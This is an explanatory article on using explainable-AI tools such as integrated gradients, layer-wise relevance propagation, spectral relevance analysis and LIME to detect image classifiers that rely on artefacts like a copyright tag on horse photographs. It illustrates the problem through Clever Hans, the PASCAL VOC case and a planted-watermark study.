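# Using explainable AI to check which features a neural network relies on when training data are scarce

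## What it means to check which features a network relies on

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters that takes in an image and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit a set of labelled examples, and the developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back. Accuracy measures how often the network is right, but not which features of the image it relies on. A network can achieve high accuracy by using something that merely accompanies the correct label, such as a source tag in the corner of horse photographs or the ground around a vehicle in a radar image, and it may then fail wherever that feature is missing. Explainable AI is the branch of research that builds tools for finding out what a network's output depends on. These tools are especially important when training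 examples are scarce, because a small collection leaves more room for accidental associations and holds fewer examples that could reveal them.

### Clever Hans

The standard comparison is with Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, spell, read and know the calendar. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and that September a commission of thirteen men reported that they had found no tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then investigated more closely from 13 October to 29 November, with Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. The results appeared as a book in German in 1907.

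In *Clever Hans* (1911, English translation), Pfungst describes removing the horse's sources of information one at a time. He held up numbered cards, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew it and in 8% of the 49 in which the questioner did not. Pfungst then used large blinders, and Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. So Hans needed to see a person who knew the answer.

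The cue turned out to be posture. Questioners bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count was right, which stopped it. Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. This was stronger evidence than the blinders, because Pfungst changed only the cue, not the question, and Hans's answer changed with the cue.

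The story of Hans illustrates most of the terms used for networks. The *intended feature* is the aspect of the input that the task is about, such as the arithmetic problem for Hans or the lesion, vehicle or spoken words for a network. An *artefact* is a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but has no stable connection to it, like the questioner's posture in Hans's case. *Reliance* on a feature means that changing that feature alone changes the trained network's output. A *Clever Hans predictor* is a network that gives right answers by relying on an artefact. The *collection environment* is the set of conditions under which people gathered the training data, and the *deployment environment* is the set under which they use the network. Reliance on an artefact can stay harmless for years if the artefact still correlates with the label in deployment, but it becomes harmful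 when that correlation breaks.

### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose an artefact

Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. This guards against a network that has memorised its training images, but not against one that relies on an artefact, because a random split puts the artefact in both sets.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have solved the original test set, based on shape, location or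 the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on those images, so accuracy on them cannot show which rule the network learned, however many images the test set contains.

The strangers who questioned Hans were in effect a test set from the same source as the training data, because they too knew the answers and bent forward to watch.

Sometimes using an artefact improves a network's accuracy on the collected data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's opinion, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on that dataset has to use the ink. In deployment, the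 network would help to form the diagnosis, and there would be no ink in the photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues mainly study cases where the intended feature would work as well as another, but the training procedure has no way to prefer it. They call such a procedure underspecified, meaning that it can return many networks that have equally good held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. They repeated training in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Accuracy on held-out data hardly changed, but results varied on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. The seed could even affect which shortcut a network learned. Checking one trained network therefore does not show which features another relies on,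 even if both came from the same code and data.

### Two effects of scarce data

Scarcity makes all this worse in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

One way an irrelevant feature can match the labels is by chance. Suppose a task has yes/no labels and each image has 10,000 irrelevant yes/no features, each of which behaves like an independent fair coin. The probability that a given feature matches every label in a set of 10 images is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of the 10,000 will match perfectly. With 20 images the probability is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and the expected number of perfect matches is about 0.01. Near matches become rare a little more slowly, with about 107 features agreeing with at least 9 labels out of 10 and about 2 agreeing with at least 18 out of 20. Real pixels are not independent, since neighbouring pixels vary together, but the calculation shows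 how quickly chance matches become rare as the set grows. An ordinary held-out test also exposes them, because a feature that matched by chance in training will match new labels only half the time, and a network that relies on it alone will drop to 50% accuracy. But when data are scarce the test set tends to be small too, and a useless rule still gets all of 10 test images right about once in a thousand tries.

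The other effect is biased collection, which more data of the same kind does not correct. If one hospital supplied the sick patients and another the healthy ones, ten times as many scans from the same two hospitals will carry the same association between hospital and illness. Geirhos and colleagues, writing about datasets far larger than those in scarce-data problems, point out that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

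A larger biased set does contain more *counterexamples*, examples in which the artefact and the label do not go together as they usually do. If a marker appears on 95% of the images of one class, a set of 20 images of that class will contain one without the marker on average, and there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it will contain none. A set of 2,000 will contain about 100. The bias is the same in both sets, but in the larger one a network that follows the marker alone makes a noticeable number of mistakes, and a developer who looks for the exceptions can find them.

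A handful of counterexamples may not influence training much. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a network can overfit the few it has, fitting the individual details of those images while still relying on the artefact for all others. Counterexamples are also scarce in the validation set, the data developers use to choose between versions of a network. If that set has two counterexamples, the results of a version that ignores the artefact and one that depends on it may differ on only those two images.

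### Attribution

An attribution method divides the credit for a network's output on one input among the parts of that input. The number each part receives for its contribution is its *attribution*. A *heatmap* shows these numbers as colours over an input image.

The obvious way to assign credit is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input value changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of what goes wrong. Let the score rise in step with an input x from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a *baseline* x′, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

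attributionᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's score, i indexes the input values, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

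Suppose a network's score for "horse" is 1 × shape + 3 × tag, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the baseline is 0 for both. The gradient is 1 for the shape and 3 for the tag everywhere along the path from the baseline to the input.

| Image | Score | Attribution to shape | Attribution to tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and tag | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Shape, no tag | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tag, no shape | 3 | 0 | 3 |

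When both features are present, the heatmap shows that the network relies heavily on the tag, which receives three quarters of the score. When the tag is absent, its attribution is (0 − 0) × 3 = 0, so the heatmap of the untagged horse shows only the shape. A person who looked only at untagged images would conclude that the network recognises horses by their shape. Yet the network is the same in every row, and adding a tag to the untagged image would raise its score from 1 to 4. If the network answers "horse" whenever the score exceeds 2, it misses the untagged horse and wrongly answers "horse" when an image contains only the tag.

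The zero comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so it depends on the baseline. With a baseline that has the tag and no shape, the untagged image gets an attribution of (0 − 1) × 3 = −3 for the tag, which shows the network's reliance on it. But only somebody who already suspected the tag would choose that baseline. The same factor gives every black pixel an attribution of zero when the baseline is a black image, which is a problem if the artefact is a dark border.

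Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. The proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out other reasonable methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each such characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The 2017 paper includes an example where reasonable methods disagree. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive gives each of them half. For a network that needs both the shape and the tag before it answers "horse", the choice of method could determine whether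 the tag shows up in the heatmap.

Heatmaps are also hard to judge because nobody knows beforehand which features a network uses. A strange heatmap may mean that the network relies on strange features or that the explanation method is poor. To get around this, experimenters can add a *planted artefact* to the data so that they know the right explanation in advance.

### Removing part of the input

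*Test-time removal* hides part of the input from an already trained network, as the blinders did with Hans, and measures the change in its output. It tests whether this network's output depends on the hidden part, which is close to the definition of reliance.

How one removes the part matters a good deal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies a family of explanation methods by three choices: how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. To measure reliance on a single variable, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, swap its values between examples, so that each value stays realistic but no longer carries information about the label. They then divide the model's average error after the swap by its error before, and call this ratio model reliance. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio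 of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. They also show that equally accurate models can have quite different ratios for the same variable, which agrees with what D'Amour's group saw when they changed the seed.

Removing a feature from an image is harder, because a picture with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training set. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this mismatch can distort a result. They took a network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the drop came largely from testing the first network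 on a kind of image absent from its training. Hiding a small tag changes an image much less, but it could distort a result in the same way. It helps to fill the gap with plausible background, and to hide an equally large patch elsewhere for comparison.

A test may also fail to remove a feature completely. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests with them nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful cases. Pfungst remarks that anyone who counted them as tests without vision would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs. Similarly, if a mask leaves the edge of an artefact visible, the network can still use it, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the artefact.

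*Retrained removal* means training a new network on inputs with a part hidden. Hooker and colleagues proposed it as a way to grade attribution methods. They delete the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy drops. This avoids testing a network on kinds of images it never saw in training, but the result shows what information about the label the remaining input contains, not what an existing network uses.

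The horse score illustrates the difference. Suppose that every horse picture in a collection contains both the shape and the tag. A new network trained on the same pictures with the tags cropped out may reach full accuracy from the shape alone, but the old network still computes 1 × shape + 3 × tag and still fails on untagged horses. Similarly, if a network trained only on the corner where the tag sits reaches high accuracy, that shows that the corner predicts the label. This is worth knowing before anyone trusts an accuracy figure from this collection, but an existing network might still give the corner no weight.

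Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and that if it does not drop, the pixels were either useless or redundant. Redundancy is a problem here because an artefact and an intended feature that both predict the label are redundant with each other. Even a drop supports a conclusion about the original network only if the two networks learned similar rules, and a change of random seed can make those rules differ. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses the procedure to compare explanation methods, describes its result as more an indication of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

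Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then deleted features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative features. They count the early fall as a failure of test-time removal, because it makes uninformative features look important. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel that noise in the other 4. If the fitted model did so, it depended on the 12. The early fall is probably correct about which features that model relied on, even though it is misleading about which features carry information about the label.

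Retraining can also give misleading results. If the hidden region has a different shape or position for each class, the new network can learn to predict the label from the mask, so high accuracy may come from the mask's outline rather than the remaining pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reviews several studies that identified this problem. A mask of the same size and position in every image is safer.

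### Concept tests and counterfactual images

A *concept test* checks whether the output is sensitive to something a person has named, such as "striped" or "has a tag". In the common version, one collects examples with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups, and measures how the score changes with a small step in that direction. Delzer and Bender describe these directions, called concept activation vectors, as a measure of sensitivity to human-defined concepts. The test can detect an artefact with no fixed place in the image, such as a colour cast, which a heatmap would not show clearly. However, somebody has to think of the concept first and find examples of it. If every striped example also happens to be dark, the direction will mix the two, so biased collection can affect the test as well as the training data.

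A *counterfactual image* is an image altered as little as possible so that the network changes its answer. Painting a tag into the picture of the untagged horse raises its score from 1 to 4 and changes the answer to "horse", so a counterfactual image can reveal the reliance that the heatmap of the same picture did not show. Nobody needs to suspect the tag beforehand, as long as the program that alters the image can draw one. If the alteration touches only the tag, the change of answer meets the definition of reliance directly. In practice, the program may alter several things at once, and a person then has to judge which of them mattered. The program also tends to return only one of many sufficient changes. For the same picture, it might strengthen the outline of the horse until the score passes 2, without adding a tag.

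## Horse photographs with a source tag, and a later test of the heatmaps

The horse photographs with a tag in the corner come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to compare image-recognition methods. Each photograph carries one or more of 20 labels, such as horse, boat, aeroplane or sofa. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on this set in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In both the training set and the test set, about a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, which went unnoticed for almost a decade. The tag is there because these photographs come from the same online collection of horse pictures.

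### Two classifiers with nearly equal scores on horses

One of the two classifiers was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older system that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of the image by their edges and records how these descriptions deviate from 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, and a linear classifier for each label then computes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier study of the same pair, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) suggest that Fisher vectors may still be viable when there are few training examples, because they have fewer parameters to fit.

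The Fisher vector classifier, not the neural network, relied on the tag, but its test scores didn't reveal this. The benchmark uses average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that show a class above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the neural network scored 72% and the Fisher vector classifier 60%. On sheep, the neural network led by about 25 points. On horses, the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the Fisher vector classifier appeared to recognize horses well.

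### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps that exposed the tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share of it. The share each unit or pixel receives is called its relevance.

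Each unit in a network adds up contributions from the layer below. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the value of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If each unit j in the upper layer holds relevance Rⱼ, then unit i in the lower layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances sum to the score.

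A network could compute the horse score of 1 × shape + 3 × tag in two steps. Hidden unit A adds the shape and the tag, hidden unit B doubles the tag, and the output adds A and B. With both features present, A is 2, B is 2 and the score is 4. The method then passes this score back through the network. A and B contributed equally, so each receives a relevance of 2. Half of A's value came from the shape and half from the tag, so each gets 1 from A. All of B's value came from the tag, so the tag gets 2 from B. The shape ends up with 1 and the tag with 3, as with integrated gradients and a baseline of zero. An absent tag contributes nothing and gets no relevance, so this method also misses the network's reliance on the tag in untagged images.

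Contributions can also be negative. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, the rule gives those inputs relevances of 3 and −1. A negative relevance means that the input counted against the class. When contributions nearly cancel, the relevances become very large. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the inputs would get 60 and −58. A variant called the ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, but some of the total relevance is lost. Another variant, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. In a common setting (α = 2, β = −1), the positive contributions together get twice the unit's relevance, and the negative ones together get the unit's relevance with its sign reversed. The inputs that contributed 3 and −1 would then get 4 and −2.

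Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε-rule for the Fisher vector classifier and the αβ-rule for the neural network. For the Fisher vector heatmaps, they also needed a "flat" rule to get from patch descriptions to pixels. This rule spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes those heatmaps coarser. Some of the difference between the two heatmaps of a photograph may therefore come from the rules.

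The 2015 comparison of the same classifiers checked whether the Fisher vector heatmaps were meaningful. Bach and colleagues replaced image regions with random content, and the score fell faster when they started with the regions of highest relevance than when they replaced regions in random order. This is test-time removal applied to the heatmap as a whole. It shows that the heatmaps rank regions better than chance, which is a fairly weak requirement.

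### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

For a horse photograph with a source tag, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the photograph as containing a horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of its heatmap stayed the same. The neural network's score barely changed.

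They also made an image of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in it, but did detect one when they pasted the tag into the corner.

Pasting the tag onto a car photograph is a stronger test than removing it from a horse photograph. A smudge left by the retouching might lower a horse score, but it would be unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse. Pfungst's deliberate bending was a stronger test than his blinders for the same reason. The neural network serves as a control for the removal test, because the same edit did not change its answer.

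These edits concern a handful of images. The 2019 paper also compares all the horse photographs in the test set that have the tag with those that lack it. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged group, while the neural network found about the same share in both. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit, because the two groups contain different photographs and may differ in other ways, which can be misleading. In the paper, for example, both classifiers did better on photographs with show-jumping hurdles, but such photographs also tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump. According to the heatmaps, the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the neural network used the horses and the riders' knees.

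The tag cannot fully explain the classifier's performance on horses, because four fifths of the horse photographs do not have one, and a classifier that recognised only the tag would not reach an average precision of 80%. Deleting the tags would have removed one artefact but left the hurdles in the photographs. The heatmaps suggest that the Fisher vector classifier relied on surroundings in several classes. For boats, it relied on the water in the lower part of the image, so much so that parts of a boat that blocked the view of the water counted against the label. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

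Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the neural network did better. First, the Fisher vector classifier computes separate numbers for each strip and quarter of the image, so it can easily give weight to whatever tends to appear in one corner. Second, the neural network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with several categories of horse-like animals, and only needed to adapt what it had learned. The second reason matters when training data are scarce, because it suggests that earlier training on other data can protect against an artefact in a small collection. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier training, because the two systems also differ in design and learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC.

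### Spectral relevance analysis

Someone had to look at the right heatmap to notice the tag, and checking thousands of heatmaps takes a long time. The 2019 paper therefore proposes spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

The analysis handles one class at a time, computing a heatmap for every image in that class. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid so that photographs of different shapes can be compared. It then links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. The number of these neighbours is the logarithm of the number of images, about 5 for 150 images.

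The next step finds out whether the linked heatmaps fall into separate groups. Let W be a table that records which heatmaps have a link, and D a table with each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L = D − W, numbers that summarise the structure of the links, reveal the groups, because the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Strictly there is now only one group, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still gives away the two pairs. Real heatmaps almost always have some links between groups, so the analysis looks for a jump of this kind, called an eigengap. (The paper uses a rescaled version of L, so that classes of different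 sizes can be compared.)

A standard clustering program then groups similar heatmaps, and a person looks at examples from each group. The person is needed because the program cannot recognise that one set of horse photographs shows riders and another shows copyright tags.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. In one group the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In the other two it lay on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other, presumably because the tag lands in different cells once the heatmaps have the same shape. The same analysis found no such separate groups in the photographs themselves or in the neural network's heatmaps. "Horse" also had the lowest second eigenvalue of all 20 classes for the Fisher vector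 classifier, so a developer who checked the most suspicious class first would have started with the horse photographs.

The analysis also revealed an artefact in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels along its edges. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was on those bands.

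Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by filling the bands in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it much less than a uniform random colour did. The result for noise is weak evidence by itself, because the network had never seen such borders. But sky-blue bands also raised the aeroplane score of photographs that contained no aeroplane, which is the same kind of evidence as the tag on the car. The effect was larger for bands at the top and bottom than for bands at the sides, as expected if the network had learned from photographs of the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network did not depend mainly on the borders to recognise aeroplanes. They leave the problem to be corrected in later versions of the network, its training data and its padding. Researchers have since used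 groups found in this way as labels when correcting networks.

The analysis groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so it will probably miss an artefact that appears in a different place each time. It also needs enough images to form a group. If a class has 20 photographs and a fifth of them have a tag, that is only four images, and four similar heatmaps could easily be a coincidence.

### A controlled test with cats and dogs

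This work began with a heatmap that highlighted a tag, which suggested that the classifier had learned to use the tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Feature salience*. A tag has sharp edges and a distinct brightness, so a method that tends to highlight conspicuous features would highlight it whatever the classifier had learned.

They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, using a translucent watermark as a planted artefact. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the *balanced* version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random seeds.

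Each network then classified test images of all three kinds. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog image a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat image. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
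| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the label, so they clearly relied on it, even though about 1,340 of their 6,720 training images were counterexamples. The smaller fall on images without watermarks makes sense because they all lose the same push towards "dog". This affects the ranking of dogs above cats less than when half the images of each animal get the push.

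Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and the ε and αβ variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each heatmap, they divided the average attribution of the watermark pixels by the average attribution of all pixels in the image. This ratio rose from about 1 without the watermark to about 2 with it in all three groups of networks: the confounded networks, the balanced networks and those that had never seen a watermark. The last group had the highest ratios.

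They calculated R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a given factor accounts for. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data accounted for 2% to 3%. This second figure is the relevant one for finding artefacts, because the watermark is an artefact in the confounded data and harmless in the balanced data. Training accounted for more of the variation, 8% to 31%, when the comparison included the networks trained without watermarks.

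Two simple procedures that don't use the network gave similar results. One applied an edge-detection filter to the image, and the other used the image's brightness as the attribution.

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But the watermark received less than its share of the attribution, instead of more, with Gradient SHAP and the ε variant, and also with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ variant still marked it. This is partly due to the problem integrated gradients has with black pixels when the baseline is black, which the basic rule of relevance propagation shares. Whether an artefact shows up can therefore depend on whether white is coded as 1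 or 0, which has no bearing on the task.

A second experiment used brightness as the artefact. The task was to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The AUROC of networks trained on that version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. For four of the five methods, the attribution to brightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, regardless of the network's training data. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes in brightness only in the confounded networks.

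### Features that help without carrying information

In the balanced data, the watermark carries no information about the animal, but a good network may still have to use it.

Suppose that a label is +1 or −1 and a classifier sees two inputs:

x₁ = label + noise
x₂ = noise

x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 69% of the time, and x₂ alone is no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals the label, so the best predictor subtracts x₂ from x₁. An input like x₂, which carries no information about the label but helps remove noise from another input, is called a *suppressor*.

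If the label is +1 and the noise is 5, then x₁ is 6, x₂ is 5 and the score is 1. Relevance propagation gives 6 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. If x₂ alone changes to 8, the score drops to −2 and the answer flips. So the predictor relies on x₂, as the attribution correctly shows. But it would be wrong to take the large attribution as a sign of an artefact, because x₂ has no association with the label in the data. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker's simulated data could act as suppressors in the same way.

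Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, give the example of a background that reflects the general lighting of a photograph. A network can use it to correct the brightness of the object in front. They hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so any attribution to a suppressor such as this background is an error. This standard seems too strict for somebody who wants to know what a particular network depends on. But it points to a second check that anyone looking for artefacts needs to make, counting how often the feature appears in each class. The horse tag passes both checks, since it appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs and hardly ever elsewhere.

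Relying on a suppressor can also cause errors. If the noise in x₂ stops matching the noise in x₁, as it might when a different lamp lights the background, x₁ − x₂ contains two separate noises. Its sign is then right only 64% of the time, which is worse than using x₁ alone. The networks trained on the balanced data did just as well on images without the watermark, so the watermark did not cause this problem for them.

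### How much the 2026 study shows

Some of the attribution that Clark and colleagues treat as uninformative may be correct. The balanced networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to help them detect the fur underneath. The watermark affected even the networks that had never seen one, whose AUROC was 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half the images had the watermark, and 0.85 on the confounded images. Since most of the watermarked images in the confounded set were dogs, this suggests that the unfamiliar mark pushed the score slightly towards "cat", although the results varied considerably between networks. If so, these networks relied on the watermark to some degree, and a heatmap that highlights it is not simply wrong, but it still can't distinguish a learned shortcut from a reaction to something new.

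The use of absolute values is a more technical problem. Heatmaps from relevance propagation have signs. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red pixels support the class and blue ones contradict it. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs because they wanted to measure importance without regard to a particular class. But suppose that a watermark covers four pixels. In a confounded network, each might have an attribution of +1, which adds 4 to the dog score. In a balanced network, they might have +1, −1, +1 and −1, which add up to zero. The absolute values are the same in both cases, although only the first network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog. Signed totals might have separated the two kinds of network better than a 2% to 3% share suggests, but that is an open question. A person looking at a watermark full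 of strong red and blue pixels would probably think it important anyway.

The figure of 2% to 3% is also small partly because the calculation combines images with and without the watermark, and the presence of the watermark accounts for most of the variation. Even with that part excluded, the average difference between confounded and balanced training accounts for at most about a tenth of the remaining variation, so the method of calculation doesn't fully explain the heatmaps' poor result.

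Evidence from the 2019 paper suggests that heatmaps reflect more than how conspicuous a feature is. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and saved a copy at each of 200 stages of training. They then computed heatmaps for every copy on the same recorded frames. Relevance built up first on the ball, then on the paddle, and after about 40 stages on the gaps at the sides of the wall, where a skilled player sends the ball through. Because the frames were identical, the change must have come from the networks. The two heatmaps of the tagged horse also support this, since only one marked the tag, though the different propagation rules may have contributed. Clark and colleagues accept that what a network has learned plays some part. They also tested only one network design, with default settings, and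 the classifier that relied on the horse tag was not a neural network.

Their study does undermine inferences from a single heatmap. A bright patch on a tag would appear if the classifier relied on the tag as a shortcut, but it might also appear if the tag were merely conspicuous. In their account of the 2019 case, the claim that relevance propagation reveals what a classifier has learned rests on two observations, that the heatmap marked the tag and that the tag was correlated with the class. The edited photographs provide a third observation, that the edits changed the classifier's answers, which does not depend on any heatmap. The proof that the cat and dog networks relied on the watermark also came from changing the images and measuring how well the networks did.

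The finding about the padding of the aeroplane photographs has similar support, but the finding about the hurdles has less. The claim that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles and the neural network did not rests on the heatmaps and on a comparison of different photographs, and a heatmap might mark hurdles simply because they have high contrast. Editing the hurdles out of some photographs, and into others without horses, would settle whether each model used them.

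## Whether explanations reveal an artefact nobody is looking for

Somebody found the source tag on the horse photographs by looking at a heatmap and recognising what was in its bright corner. A developer who already suspects an artefact can paste it into other images and check whether the network's answers change, so explanation tools are most useful when nobody suspects anything yet. The best-known evidence that they help in such cases is an experiment with wolves and huskies.

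### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran these through the early layers of a network Google had already trained and fitted a simple linear classifier to the outputs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

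They explained its answers with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a form of test-time removal that works on any classifier. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then looks for weights that predict these outputs from the visible patches, by making the following sum over all copies as small as possible:

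Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and z′ records whether each patch is visible (1) or grey (0). The list w holds one weight per patch, so w·z′ is the total weight of the visible patches. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, so that a person can understand the result.

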